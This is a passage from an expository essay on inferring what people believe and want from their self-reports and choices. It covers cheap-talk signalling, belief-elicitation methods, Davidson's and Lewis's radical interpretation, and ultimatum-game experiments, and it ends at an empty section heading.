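Taking the negative square root gives the other solution, b = −0.8, in which statements are right 10% of the time, choices 20% and friends 30%. It fits the survey equally well, because it differs from the first only in which group gets which label. Statisticians call this label swapping. The inverted Nora of the previous section, who wants tea and always acts against her wishes, is an example of this second solution.

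Assuming that people are more often right than wrong about what they want rules out the negative root. If the groups were people who had and hadn't seen the forecast, the same kind of assumption would be an ordinary factual one, and the researcher could test it by checking a few browsing histories. But to test it for wants, she could check only more of what people say and choose, and that evidence could be read in the same two ways. Since no behaviour could supply the assumption, it is normative in the sense relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

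This normative assumption is very weak, however. The neighbours had to supply their own figure for how often people tell the truth, whereas the researcher needs to assume only that one of her three indicators is right more than half the time. The agreement rates then determine whether the same is true of the other two. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. Conditional independence, which is a factual claim about how errors arise, is far easier to doubt.

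### Speakers with something to gain

Both the neighbours and the survey researcher assumed that errors in what people say don't depend on what the listener will do. But people often talk to influence a decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something that a listener needs for a decision affecting them both. The two want somewhat different decisions, and what the speaker says affects them only through the decision the listener makes. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

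*Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game* (Utgoff, 2005) sets out the algebra for one case. Suppose Nora's landlord is going to fit an awning over her balcony and asks how much the sun bothers her. The true answer is a number m, which he thinks is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. He wants an awning of width m, and she wants one of width m + b, where b is her bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the actual width and the width they want. Both know b.

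If he believed her number, she would add b to m. Since he knows that, he would subtract b, so she would add more. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, she in effect tells him only which of several intervals contains m. He then fits the awning that suits the middle of that interval.

The lengths of the intervals follow from one requirement. If m is exactly at the boundary between two intervals, Nora must be indifferent between the two awnings, since otherwise people just beside the boundary would switch to the message that got them the better one. Call the boundary a and the lengths of the intervals below and above it L and L′. Her ideal width, a + b, has to be halfway between the midpoints a − L/2 and a + L′/2, which gives

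L′ − L = 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 1/20, that is 1/5. Three intervals have lengths L, L + 1/5 and L + 2/5, which add up to 1 if L is 2/15, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals cannot fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5. Nora can therefore convey at most three different messages, however many words she uses:

| What she says | What he can conclude | Awning he fits |
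|---|---|---|
| "It hardly bothers me" | m is between 0 and 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "It bothers me somewhat" | m is between 2/15 and 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "It bothers me a lot" | m is between 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 |

The speaker's report narrows down how much something bothers her but doesn't settle it, and asking again gets the same answer. The report that goes against her interest is the most precise. "It hardly bothers me" leaves less than a seventh of the range open, while "it bothers me a lot" leaves more than half.

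The landlord can learn more when her bias is smaller. With a bias of 1/100 there can be seven messages, but with a bias of 1/4 or more there can be only one, which conveys nothing. Talk is also worthless if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk points out.

To interpret Nora's messages, he must already know b, which is a fact about what she wants. He must also know which equilibrium they are in. At a bias of 1/20, there is also an equilibrium with two messages and a cut point at 2/5, and one in which he ignores everything she says. So the model helps a listener who knows the speaker's motive towards him and wants to learn something else about her. If he is wrong about the motive, he will misread all her messages in the same direction.

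Consulting more people helps only partly. Lu (2017) studies several biased speakers and looks for equilibria that hold under many kinds of doubt about how accurately each speaker has observed the facts. The speakers still don't reveal everything in these equilibria, though the analysis supports the intuitive advice to consult people whose biases are small and opposite.

Asking for a comparison can also help. Utgoff considers a professor who wants both of two students to get the best possible jobs. The professor would always praise each student as highly as possible, so praise for either one alone would be uninformative, but in one equilibrium the professor truthfully says which student is better. Similarly, even if Nora would exaggerate any complaint to her landlord, he may still be able to believe her when she says she minds the sun more than the draughts.

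Another line of theory assumes that speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because listeners can verify what they say. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication uses either that assumption or cheap talk. Reports about one's own mind are usually closer to cheap talk, because Nora can show her landlord the forecast she read but can't show him that she believed it. But cheap-talk models leave out people's dislike of lying, which laboratory experiments have measured, so they probably understate how much people reveal.

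### A choice that exposes a misreport

A researcher who suspects a motive can sometimes set up another choice that depends on it. The voter in the previous section reported a 0.5 chance that her party would win. That report fits two descriptions of her. In one, she believes the election is a coin toss. In the other, she believes her party has a 0.8 chance of winning, and she values the prize at 0.625 after a win and 2.5 after a loss.

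Tsakas separates such descriptions by using what he calls an influential action, something the experimenter can do that makes the event more likely. Here it could be a donation to the party's campaign. The voter chooses between two coin tosses:

- With the risky lottery, heads brings her the prize and her party the donation, and tails brings nothing to either.
- With the hedging lottery, heads brings her the prize, and tails brings her party the donation.

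The donation has a 50% chance either way, so she can't help her party by choosing one lottery over the other. She decides only whether to have her chance of the prize in the case where the party gets the donation or in the case where it doesn't. Suppose the donation would raise the confident voter's probability of a win from 0.8 to 0.84. The prize is then worth, on average,

0.84 × 0.625 + 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.925

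with the donation, and 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 without it. She hedges. The coin-toss voter values the prize at 1 in both cases and is indifferent. Tsakas proves the general rule: someone who prefers the hedging lottery has reported too low a probability, someone who prefers the risky one has reported too high a probability, and someone who is indifferent has reported her actual belief.

The test shows only the direction of the error, so it can't distinguish a hedging voter who believes 0.55 from one who believes 0.95. It works only if she maximizes expected utility, the coin is exactly fair, and she agrees about whether the action makes the event more or less likely. She must also have no other reason to care about the action. Tsakas gives the example of a young economist estimating the chance that a journal will accept her paper. Lobbying a friendly editor would raise the chance, but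 using that as the action would spoil the test if she had ethical objections to lobbying.

### Asking about something she has no stake in

Tsakas later found a way to identify the belief itself. In his example, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, has left a man paralysed, and his wife would get more out of money if he recovered. Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. A researcher who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she would also be indifferent if she thought his chance was 10% and money were worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery.

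Now suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. The researcher pays the wife for accurately estimating how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he recovered, she has no reason to care which he was given. Money is then worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so its value to her doesn't distort her answers.

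She says 0.80 and 0.40. If x is her overall probability that he recovers, these answers have to average out to the known 50% chance of the drug:

0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, so x = 0.25.

The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.50 chance that he gets the placebo gives 0.10. Since a placebo shouldn't change his prospects, she would have put his chance of recovery at 10% if there had been no trial.

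Tsakas calls the trial a proxy and sets out four conditions for one. The wife must have no stake in the proxy once the outcome is known, some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, she must accept the stated odds, and the proxy must be related to the outcome. Choices can test the last condition only if the researcher assumes the first, and they can't support any of the first three. If the wife didn't accept the stated odds and privately thought the chance of getting the drug was 60%, the same two answers would mean she put his chance of recovery without the drug at 25%.

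This lets the researcher look for assumptions that are easy to believe. Tsakas compares it to econometricians' use of instrumental variables, which replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. For example, if the placebo effect is a worry, the proxy could be a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is related to recovery. The method also assumes that the wife revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that researchers could adjust the method for people who don't follow the rule, given extra data on how those people revise their beliefs.

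### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Scoring rules need an event that eventually happens or doesn't. No later event will reveal whether Nora wanted shade. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a method for such questions called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer the question and also predict what fraction of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

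log(fraction who gave it / average fraction predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer earns most when it is more common than people expected.

This favours honesty because a Bayesian treats her own opinion as a sample of one. Suppose everyone thinks that shade-seekers make up either 60% or 20% of umbrella carriers, and considers the two figures equally likely before taking their own case into account. Shade-seekers then expect the figure to be 50% on average, and everyone else expects 33%. If the others answer truthfully and there are many of them, a shade-seeker can expect a higher score for truthfully saying "shade" (about 0.11) than for saying "rain" (−0.19). Someone who wants to stay dry can likewise expect a higher score for "rain" (0.05) than for "shade" (−0.28).

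For this to work, respondents must share the same starting beliefs, use Bayes' rule to learn about others from their own case, and expect the others to be honest. They must also care more about their score than about what they would gain by lying, which is doubtful if Nora is determined to hide her skin condition. Label swapping is possible here too, since all the scores would stay the same if everyone exchanged "rain" and "shade" in both their answers and their predictions. The method rewards people for saying what they think is true of themselves, so a confabulator who answers sincerely scores as high as someone who is right.

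## Interpreting a speaker whose words, beliefs and desires are all unknown

The neighbours, the landlord and the survey researcher could doubt what people told them, but they all knew what the words meant. In the 1970s the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis considered an interpreter who doesn't know even that. He meets someone whose language he has never heard, and has to work out from her behaviour and surroundings what her words mean, what she believes and what she wants. Philosophers call this radical interpretation. Davidson and Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that someone believes or wants something, and they hoped to find out by asking what evidence an ideal interpreter would need.

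### A third unknown

Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine, imagined a translator who hears a man say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why this evidence doesn't establish that the word means "rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a man whose word meant "undetached rabbit part" would say yes and no to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions as a man whose word meant "rabbit". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

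Davidson gave the speaker's beliefs a larger part in the problem. Suppose Nora speaks a language that her neighbour doesn't know. She leaves home with her umbrella, looks at the sky and says "Plova." Her neighbour may be able to tell that she holds this sentence true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas report in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson thought an interpreter could know that much without knowing which truth the sentence expresses. But Nora holds it true both because of what it means and because of what she believes about the weather. She expects rain if "Plova" means that it's going to rain, and sun if it means that it's going to be sunny. Ellis reports in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson therefore called holding true a "vector" of meaning and belief.

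When Nora spoke English, the neighbour could learn her belief from her answer and then infer her desire from the umbrella. Now the neighbour doesn't know what her words mean, so the rain model and the shade model both fit her answer, each with its own translation. If Davidson is right in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* that belief, desire and meaning can't be analysed in terms of one another, the neighbour also can't eliminate one of the unknowns by defining it in terms of the others.

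Davidson starts with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what he would believe in her place, and that she reasons much as he does. With her beliefs provisionally fixed, he can work out what her words mean. If she says "Plova" when he can see rain coming and at no other time, it probably means that rain is coming. If his translations later make her say something absurd, he can decide that she has made a mistake. Davidson saw charity as a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness. He argued, as Ellis explains, that an interpreter can identify a disagreement only against a background of massive agreement, so without that agreement the interpreter would have nothing to interpret.

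### From preferences to meanings

An interpreter can agree with Nora about the weather without knowing whether she likes rain. In later work, Davidson tried to work out what a speaker means, believes and wants from her preferences about which sentences are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set out the steps in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Davidson started from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, and replaced the propositions with sentences of the speaker's own language. He couldn't use Frank Ramsey's older method, which involves offering people gambles, because the interpreter would have to describe the gambles in words the speaker understands.

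The interpreter first has to find out how her sentences combine. He looks for the connective "not both X and Y", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because "not", "and" and "or" can all be defined from it. "Not both X and X", for example, is just "not X". "Not both X and not X" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Jeffrey's theory gives a tautology a desirability of 0, since it is no news to anyone, and requires that

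p(X) × u(X) + p(not X) × u(not X) = 0,

where p is probability and u is desirability. Someone who would be glad of rain must be sorry to learn that there won't be any. The Sheffer stroke therefore leaves a pattern in her preferences. Joining a sentence to itself moves it to the other side of the neutral point, and joining the result to the original sentence always gives something neutral. The interpreter can look for this pattern without understanding a word.

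The same equation connects desirabilities to probabilities. If Nora gives a sentence a desirability of −2 and its negation a desirability of 3, the two terms cancel only if she gives the sentence odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 0.6. Once the interpreter has her probabilities, he can list the sentences she holds true and use charity to assign their meanings.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention a puzzle about the first step. If the interpreter shows Nora two written sentences and she points to one, he can't tell whether she chose it because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. If she expects rain and dreads it, the two motives favour opposite sentences. He can't tell her which question he is asking, because they have no common language. He could make the chosen sentence come true each time and hope she realises that he is asking what she wants, but then he would be relying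 on her beliefs about what he was doing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set the puzzle aside because they think the method fails even if the interpreter solves it.

### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue against the metaphysical claim that the physical facts about a person fix everything she believes, wants and means. So they imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla, but nothing about her mind or her language. He also has the theorems that decision theorists have proved for deriving beliefs and desires from preferences. They argue that every one of these theorems leaves several incompatible answers possible, applies to no actual person, or requires information that he can't get.

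Jeffrey's theory has the problem of underdetermination. In their example, two sets of probabilities represent the same preferences. One gives 0.6 to a sentence s₁ and 0.4 to a sentence s₂, and the other swaps the two numbers. The following desirabilities, which are invented, make such a swap possible when s₂ is the negation of s₁:

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
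| First description: desirability | −2 | 3 |
| Second description: probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second description: desirability | −3 | 2 |
| Probability × desirability, in both | −1.2 | 1.2 |

On both descriptions, she ranks s₂ above the neutral point and s₁ below it. As with the voter whose party might win, we can recover only the product of probability and desirability from her preferences. The general rule is to multiply each probability by 1 + c × u and divide the corresponding desirability by that same factor. Here c is 1/6, and the change preserves all her other preferences, as long as she gives nothing a desirability of −6 or less.

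Suppose that people hold a sentence true when they give it a probability above about 0.5. Karla then holds s₁ true on the first description and s₂ true on the second. If the interpreter expects rain and applies the principle of charity, on the first description he will translate s₁ as "It will rain" and conclude that she dislikes rain. On the second, he will translate s₂ that way and conclude that she likes rain.

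The threshold is uncertain too, because a high probability seems to be enough for acceptance in one case but not in another. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that people can think it very probable that their lottery ticket will lose without accepting that it will. Yet they may flatly accept that they won't buy a holiday home in the Bahamas next year.

They say that a swap is possible for any two logically independent sentences, so long as Karla isn't nearly certain of them or nearly indifferent to them. Their example is "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" and the same sentence about Copenhagen. But the rule above allows fewer swaps. If she finds two sentences equally desirable, the rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the more likely one stays more likely. So if she doesn't care which city gets the snow, her preferences show where she thinks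 snow is more likely.

The ambiguity also has little effect on a sentence the speaker is nearly sure of, because the sentence's desirability is usually close to a tautology's and so its probability barely changes. Davidson's interpreter translates sentences like this first, such as remarks about rain that is already falling on both of them. The ambiguity matters most when the speaker is unsure and cares about the outcome, which is often when a listener most wants to know what she thinks. It would disappear if her desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that.

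Leonard Savage's decision theory does yield a single set of probabilities, but it doesn't apply to real people. It requires Karla to have preferences about an act for every possible consequence, where the act produces that consequence whatever happens. A recent version by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even that is too many. If Karla believes that a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. They find it implausible that anyone must have such preferences to have beliefs at all.

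Two other proposals need facts the interpreter can't get. The philosopher James Joyce adds a separate ranking of how confident Karla is in each proposition. That would remove the ambiguity, but her confidence is what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than learn that if there is beef there will be beer. The interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meal reveals which conditional she prefers. Davidson's interpreter can't show her the two conditionals in writing, because he can't yet recognise her word for "if". Nor can he define it using the Sheffer stroke, which defines only connectives that form sentences whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Bradley's "if" isn't one of them.

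Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the difficulty is structural, because conditions that everyone can meet are too weak to separate belief from desire, and stronger ones either exclude ordinary people or assume the answer. They don't claim to have ruled out every future theory.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, listed constraints on a good interpretation of a man called Karl. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis called the Rationalization Principle. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life. He should also count as following a convention of truthfulness, simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences, and his attitudes should come out the same whether they are stated in his language or the interpreter's. The Manifestation Principle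 adds that Karl's beliefs, as he would put them himself, should normally show in his dispositions to speak. This treats speech as a report of belief, though "normally" allows for secrets and lies.

For Lewis, the interpreter uses the Rationalization Principle and charity to work out Karl's attitudes, and only then interprets his language. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson trace this order to Lewis's account of linguistic convention, which already relies on beliefs. Self-reports therefore play a late and modest part. At first, Karl's words for "I want coffee" are just sounds that he has some reason to make. By the time the interpreter can read them as a report, he has already decided whether Karl wants coffee. He made that decision without relying on the report, though he might revise it if the two fit badly.

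*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends Lewis and argues that many of the usual objections rest on misunderstandings. Elliott replies to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson that Lewis never tried to extract beliefs and desires from preferences alone, so the failure of the theorems doesn't count against him. In Lewis's fuller theory, what Karl believes depends on how he would behave after different experiences and on what the same inner states typically do in other people. Karl might want fame even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people.

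Elliott also doubts that an interpreter could infer Karl's preferences from his choices. Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. He would rather change lanes than carry on, and rather carry on than stop. To observe how he ranks carrying on and stopping, the interpreter has to take away the option of changing lanes, and Karl has to notice that it has gone. But if Karl finds that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. Removing the option would then have changed the beliefs that his original preference depended on, so his choice wouldn't reveal that preference.

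Even with all this, Lewis accepted that the causal roles of mental states leave their contents badly underdetermined. He chose among the remaining interpretations using presumptions about what people can sensibly believe and want. It would make no sense, for instance, to credit someone with a basic craving for a saucer of mud. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't avoid. Lewis conjectured, without proof, that at most one interpretation would satisfy his constraints perfectly. If several did, he thought, philosophers had yet to find all the constraints.

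### What ordinary listeners already have

Nora's real neighbour speaks English, so he can ask her about an umbrella without first working out which of her expressions is the Sheffer stroke. If he knows what "It's going to rain" means and can tell that she holds it true, he knows what she believes. Davidson at first resisted this reply. He wrote that "the problem of interpretation is domestic as well as foreign," because people who think they share a language still need some justification for thinking so. Ellis notes that Davidson later gave up the claim that all understanding involves radical interpretation.

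The reply still relies on many other speakers. The neighbour learned "rain" from people who mostly used it when rain was about, and he has checked his understanding against the weather ever since. He learned "want" partly from people who applied it to themselves, and he had nothing like the weather to check that against. A common language gives him good reason to think that Nora uses "want" as other people do. But it can't show that people in general are right about what they want, so it can't supply the assumption that the theorem about planners and rewards requires.

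Language also allows finer distinctions than choices do. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains that Davidson thought natural languages must be compositional because people with finite minds can understand endlessly many sentences, so they must build the meanings from a limited stock of words and rules. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, can work out "Mary loves John". Karla could therefore say that she would rather hear the news about chicken and white wine, though no choice of meal could have revealed this preference. Nora could say "It will probably rain, and I'd mind that a little less than you'd think", which favours the first description in the table over the second. Because words recur, an interpreter who learned "rain" in a downpour can recognise it in a forecast, where he might otherwise have mistaken s₂ for s₁.

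For this to work, words must keep their meanings from one sentence to the next, which is easy to grant. The speaker's beliefs and desires must also be as precise as her sentences, which Davidson doubted. According to Ellis, Davidson suggested that the propositions people use to describe beliefs may be "overdesigned" for the job. For example, Nora may say that the chance of rain is 61% without having any belief that distinguishes 61% from 58%.

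A third reply is that speakers have authority about their own minds. Davidson defends it in "First Person Authority" with the example of a man who says "Wagner died happy." Suppose the speaker and a listener both know that the speaker holds this sentence true and knows what he means by it. Then the speaker knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because he may have misunderstood the words. Davidson thus traces the special standing of self-reports to a difference between the speaker's and the listener's knowledge of what the speaker's words mean.

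He then has to explain why anyone should presume that speakers know what they mean. He imagines a speaker and a listener with no common language who are left alone to communicate. The best the speaker can do is apply a limited set of sounds consistently to things he thinks the listener can notice. If he manages this, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean, since nobody else speaks this language and he can't be misusing it. If he doesn't, nobody can interpret him. So speakers who can be understood usually know what they mean.

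Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, reports an objection by the philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig that the need for interpreters to assume something doesn't explain why it is true. They also argue that Davidson needs further differences between speaker and listener to get from knowledge of meaning to knowledge of belief. Davidson assumes that the speaker knows he holds the sentence true. The listener must know this too, so he must already have judged the speaker sincere. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't help someone who suspects that Nora says "rain" to hide her skin condition.

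The argument is also stronger for beliefs than for desires. When Nora says "I want shade", it shows that she knows she believes she wants shade, but that belief could be mistaken. Davidson accepts that people can be wrong about their own attitudes, though he thinks they keep a special claim to be right even when others prove them wrong. He gives them less authority about causes. If a man says he noticed that the house was on fire, he has special authority on whether he believed it was, only partial authority on whether the fire caused that belief, and none on whether there was a fire. People also have only partial authority on the reasons for their actions, which is where the experiments on confabulation find errors.

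### Where no further fact remains

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would question whether the interpreter has missed anything. In his view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can reliably predict by treating you as a rational agent who has them. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. He held that if two interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. Davidson often took a similar view, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. On this view, Karla's two descriptions may be two ways of recording one state of mind, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them gives her real probability of rain.

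The main objection is that the descriptions seem to conflict. Twenty degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, but a person who thinks rain is more likely than not differs from one who thinks the opposite. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it plausible that there is a fact about which of two things Karla believes more strongly, and if there is, interpretationism leaves it out.

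Lepore and Ludwig argue that a rational person knows her own mind without studying her behaviour, so an interpreter must allow that one of two equally supported interpretations might be right and the other wrong. Gross replies that this begs the question. A speaker may know what she thinks without evidence, and still know nothing about her thoughts that her behaviour wouldn't reveal to an ideal interpreter. Refuting Davidson this way requires a case in which she does know more than her behaviour would reveal. Gross finds a better challenge in psycholinguistics and neuroscience, where research can uncover facts about language that neither the interpreter nor the speaker can notice.

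Interpretationists also need an argument that the mind must be open to interpretation. Ellis looked for one in Davidson's writings and found that the little support Davidson gives for the idea already assumes it.

### Avowals as commitments

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Richard Moran question whether a self-report always describes something already settled. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran begins with how people answer questions about themselves. If you ask Nora whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky. If you ask her what she is going to do tonight, she may have to decide. In both cases she answers by making up her mind. McGeer, in a 1996 article, puts more weight on what people do after they answer. Someone who avows a goal can help make the avowal true by acting as a person with that goal would.

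Suppose Nora says, "I want to get fit, so I'm going to walk home from now on." Her friends can now hold her to that, and when she is tired she may walk partly because she said she would. This gives them a reason to believe her that doesn't depend on how well people observe themselves. They have to assume instead that she is able and willing to live up to what she says. That is a lot to assume about anyone, but they can see whether she keeps walking home.

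The main difficulty is that commitment can't account for everything people report. Nora can adopt the goal of getting fit, but she can't make herself enjoy the heat by saying she does, and no resolution can change why she picked up her umbrella this morning. Some attitudes also persist without any commitment. Moran discusses people who learn in therapy that they have an attitude they can't sincerely avow. Davidson remarks that psychoanalysts often count a patient's recovered ability to avow an attitude as the only solid evidence that it was there all along. If the psychoanalysts are right, the attitude existed before the patient could avow it.

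A listener may draw the wrong conclusion even when a speaker's words and conduct match. After telling her neighbour that her umbrella is for rain, Nora may start carrying it on wet days too, so that he doesn't wonder why she carries it on sunny ones. She would then look to him just like someone who had told the truth.

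## Surveys of expectations combined with records of choice

Economists can study what self-reports add to evidence from behaviour, because they can question thousands of people and also record what those people choose. They seldom did both until about 1990. Manski (2017) recalls in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* that economics students learned to believe what people do, not what they say. Many economists now ask survey respondents for probabilities, such as the chance of losing their job within a year, and use the answers alongside choices to infer what people want.

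### Why economists began to ask

Economists represent preferences with a utility function. Many combinations of a utility function and subjective probabilities lead to the same choice, as in the example of the voter whose party might win. Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, which hides this problem because it lets them calculate a set of preferences even when the assumption is false.

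In *Adolescent Econometricians*, Manski (1991) gives an example in which college raises the incomes of able students more than those of others, but young people don't know this and all expect the same gain. Able students then see no extra financial reason to enrol. An economist who assumes that they know their own gains will find that those with the most to gain are no more likely to enrol, and may conclude that young people don't care about money, even though they may care a great deal.

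Manski doubts that teenagers know how college would affect their incomes, since labour economists have published perhaps hundreds of studies on the question and still disagree. Economists also disagree about what students expect. One study assumed that students expect to earn the average income of an earlier group who chose the same subject, while another assumed that they know how income depends on ability.

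Researchers can sometimes infer both beliefs and preferences from choices if they make other assumptions. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites work that does this with exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a given factor affects one part of a decision but not another. Laboratory researchers can also fix what people want and infer what they believe. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compared people with ChatGPT by reanalysing experiments in which students saw balls from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage they came from, often for a bonus if they were right. Few people would prefer one cage to the other for its own sake, so a guess shows which cage the student thought more likely. Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely be so sure what people want.

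### Six people who divide twelve dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player, the responder, part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people want to be fair. Manski shows that it could equally be evidence of how proposers expect responders to react.

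Suppose the sum is $12 and the proposer offers c dollars. Manski considers two utility functions. A selfish proposer values only her own share, 12 − c. A fair one values the two shares multiplied together, (12 − c) × c, which is highest when they are equal. Both give a refusal a value of zero. He also considers three forms of expectation about whether the responder will accept:

- A confident proposer thinks the chance is 1/2 for an offer of nothing and rises steadily to 1 at $6, so it is 1/2 + c/12.
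- A moderate proposer thinks it rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 at $6, following c/(12 − c).
- A pessimistic proposer thinks it rises from 0 and reaches 1 only if she offers the whole $12, so it is c/12.

Each proposer makes the offer for which the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of the division is highest. For the selfish and confident proposer, an offer of $3 is worth 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, while an offer of $6 is worth only 1 × 6 = 6. For the selfish and moderate one, the two factors multiply to c up to $6, so she raises her offer until acceptance is certain and then stops. The fair and pessimistic proposer goes beyond half, because $8 is worth 8/12 × 4 × 8 = 21.3 to her and $6 is worth 6/12 × 6 × 6 = 18. The six offers are:

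| | Confident | Moderate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Fair | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. The offer alone therefore doesn't show whether a proposer cares about fairness.

Now suppose a proposer who offered $6 also says how likely she thought the responder was to accept each possible offer. If her answers fit the confident form, she must be fair, since a selfish and confident proposer would have offered $3. If they fit the pessimistic form, she must be selfish, since a fair and pessimistic one would have offered $8. If they fit the moderate form, she could be either, since fair and selfish proposers with moderate beliefs would both have offered $6.

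A second choice, made in the dictator game, could distinguish a selfish proposer from a fair one. The responder in this game has to take whatever the proposer gives him, so a selfish proposer would give nothing and a fair one would give $6, whatever they expect of responders. The researcher can use this choice to interpret the proposer's offer in the ultimatum game only if the proposer wants the same things in both games.

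A proposer's stated expectation helps identify her motive only if she acted on it. Suppose a selfish proposer offers $6 because she fears a refusal, but later says that most people would have accepted less. The researcher will wrongly classify her as fair, even though she said nothing about her own motives.

### The game with real players

For *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions* (2008), Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest ran both games in March 2004 with members of a Dutch internet panel chosen to represent the population. In the ultimatum game, 377 proposers each divided €10, and 335 responders said which of eight possible offers they would accept. The researchers left out the even split, so the offers closest to it were €4.50 and €5.50.

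After making their offers, about half the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each one, and the rest estimated how many would refuse. The estimates of refusals implied higher rates of acceptance. The wording of a later question couldn't have affected the offers, so at least some of the stated numbers were not the ones proposers had acted on. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the two wordings pushed answers equally far in opposite directions, so that the true expectation lay halfway between. They also allowed for random error in the answers and for the possibility that optimistic proposers had different preferences from pessimistic ones.

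They then estimated how much proposers disliked getting more or less than the other player. For comparison, they estimated a second model in which every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. An online supplement gives the average results from both. For a proposer who ends up ahead of the other player, they imply the following costs in euros:

| Proposer is ahead by | Cost, using stated expectations | Cost, assuming correct expectations |
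|---|---|---|
| €1 | 1.34 | 2.88 |
| €4 | 5.61 | 8.74 |
| €7 | 10.28 | 10.40 |
| €10 | 15.35 | 7.86 |

With stated expectations, proposers appear to mind a small advantage about half as much, and taking everything about twice as much, as they do in the model that assumes they know the actual acceptance rates. This is probably because responders accepted €4.50 slightly more often than €5.50, yet over half of proposers offered €5.50. If proposers are assumed to know this, the extra euro has to be explained by a strong dislike of being even slightly ahead. That model also provides little information about how they would feel about keeping everything, because responders refused an offer of nothing 95% of the time, and that alone would deter proposers from making one. The estimates for large advantages are imprecise in both models.

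The dictator game provided a test, since expectations about refusals play no part in it. Bellemare and colleagues used each model to predict the gifts of 260 other panel members:

| Gift | Actual | Predicted, using stated expectations | Predicted, assuming correct expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| €4.50 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| €5.50 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |

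The model that assumed correct expectations attributed some effects of proposers' beliefs to their preferences, and it failed once beliefs no longer mattered. This is good evidence that the stated expectations, although sensitive to wording, helped to separate what proposers believed from what they wanted.

The better model's predictions also showed Manski's ambiguity among real people. The model predicted that young, highly educated men without jobs and older, less educated ones would both make mostly even offers in the ultimatum game. The younger men would do so largely because they expected fewer refusals, and the older men because they disliked unequal shares.

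### Income and contraception

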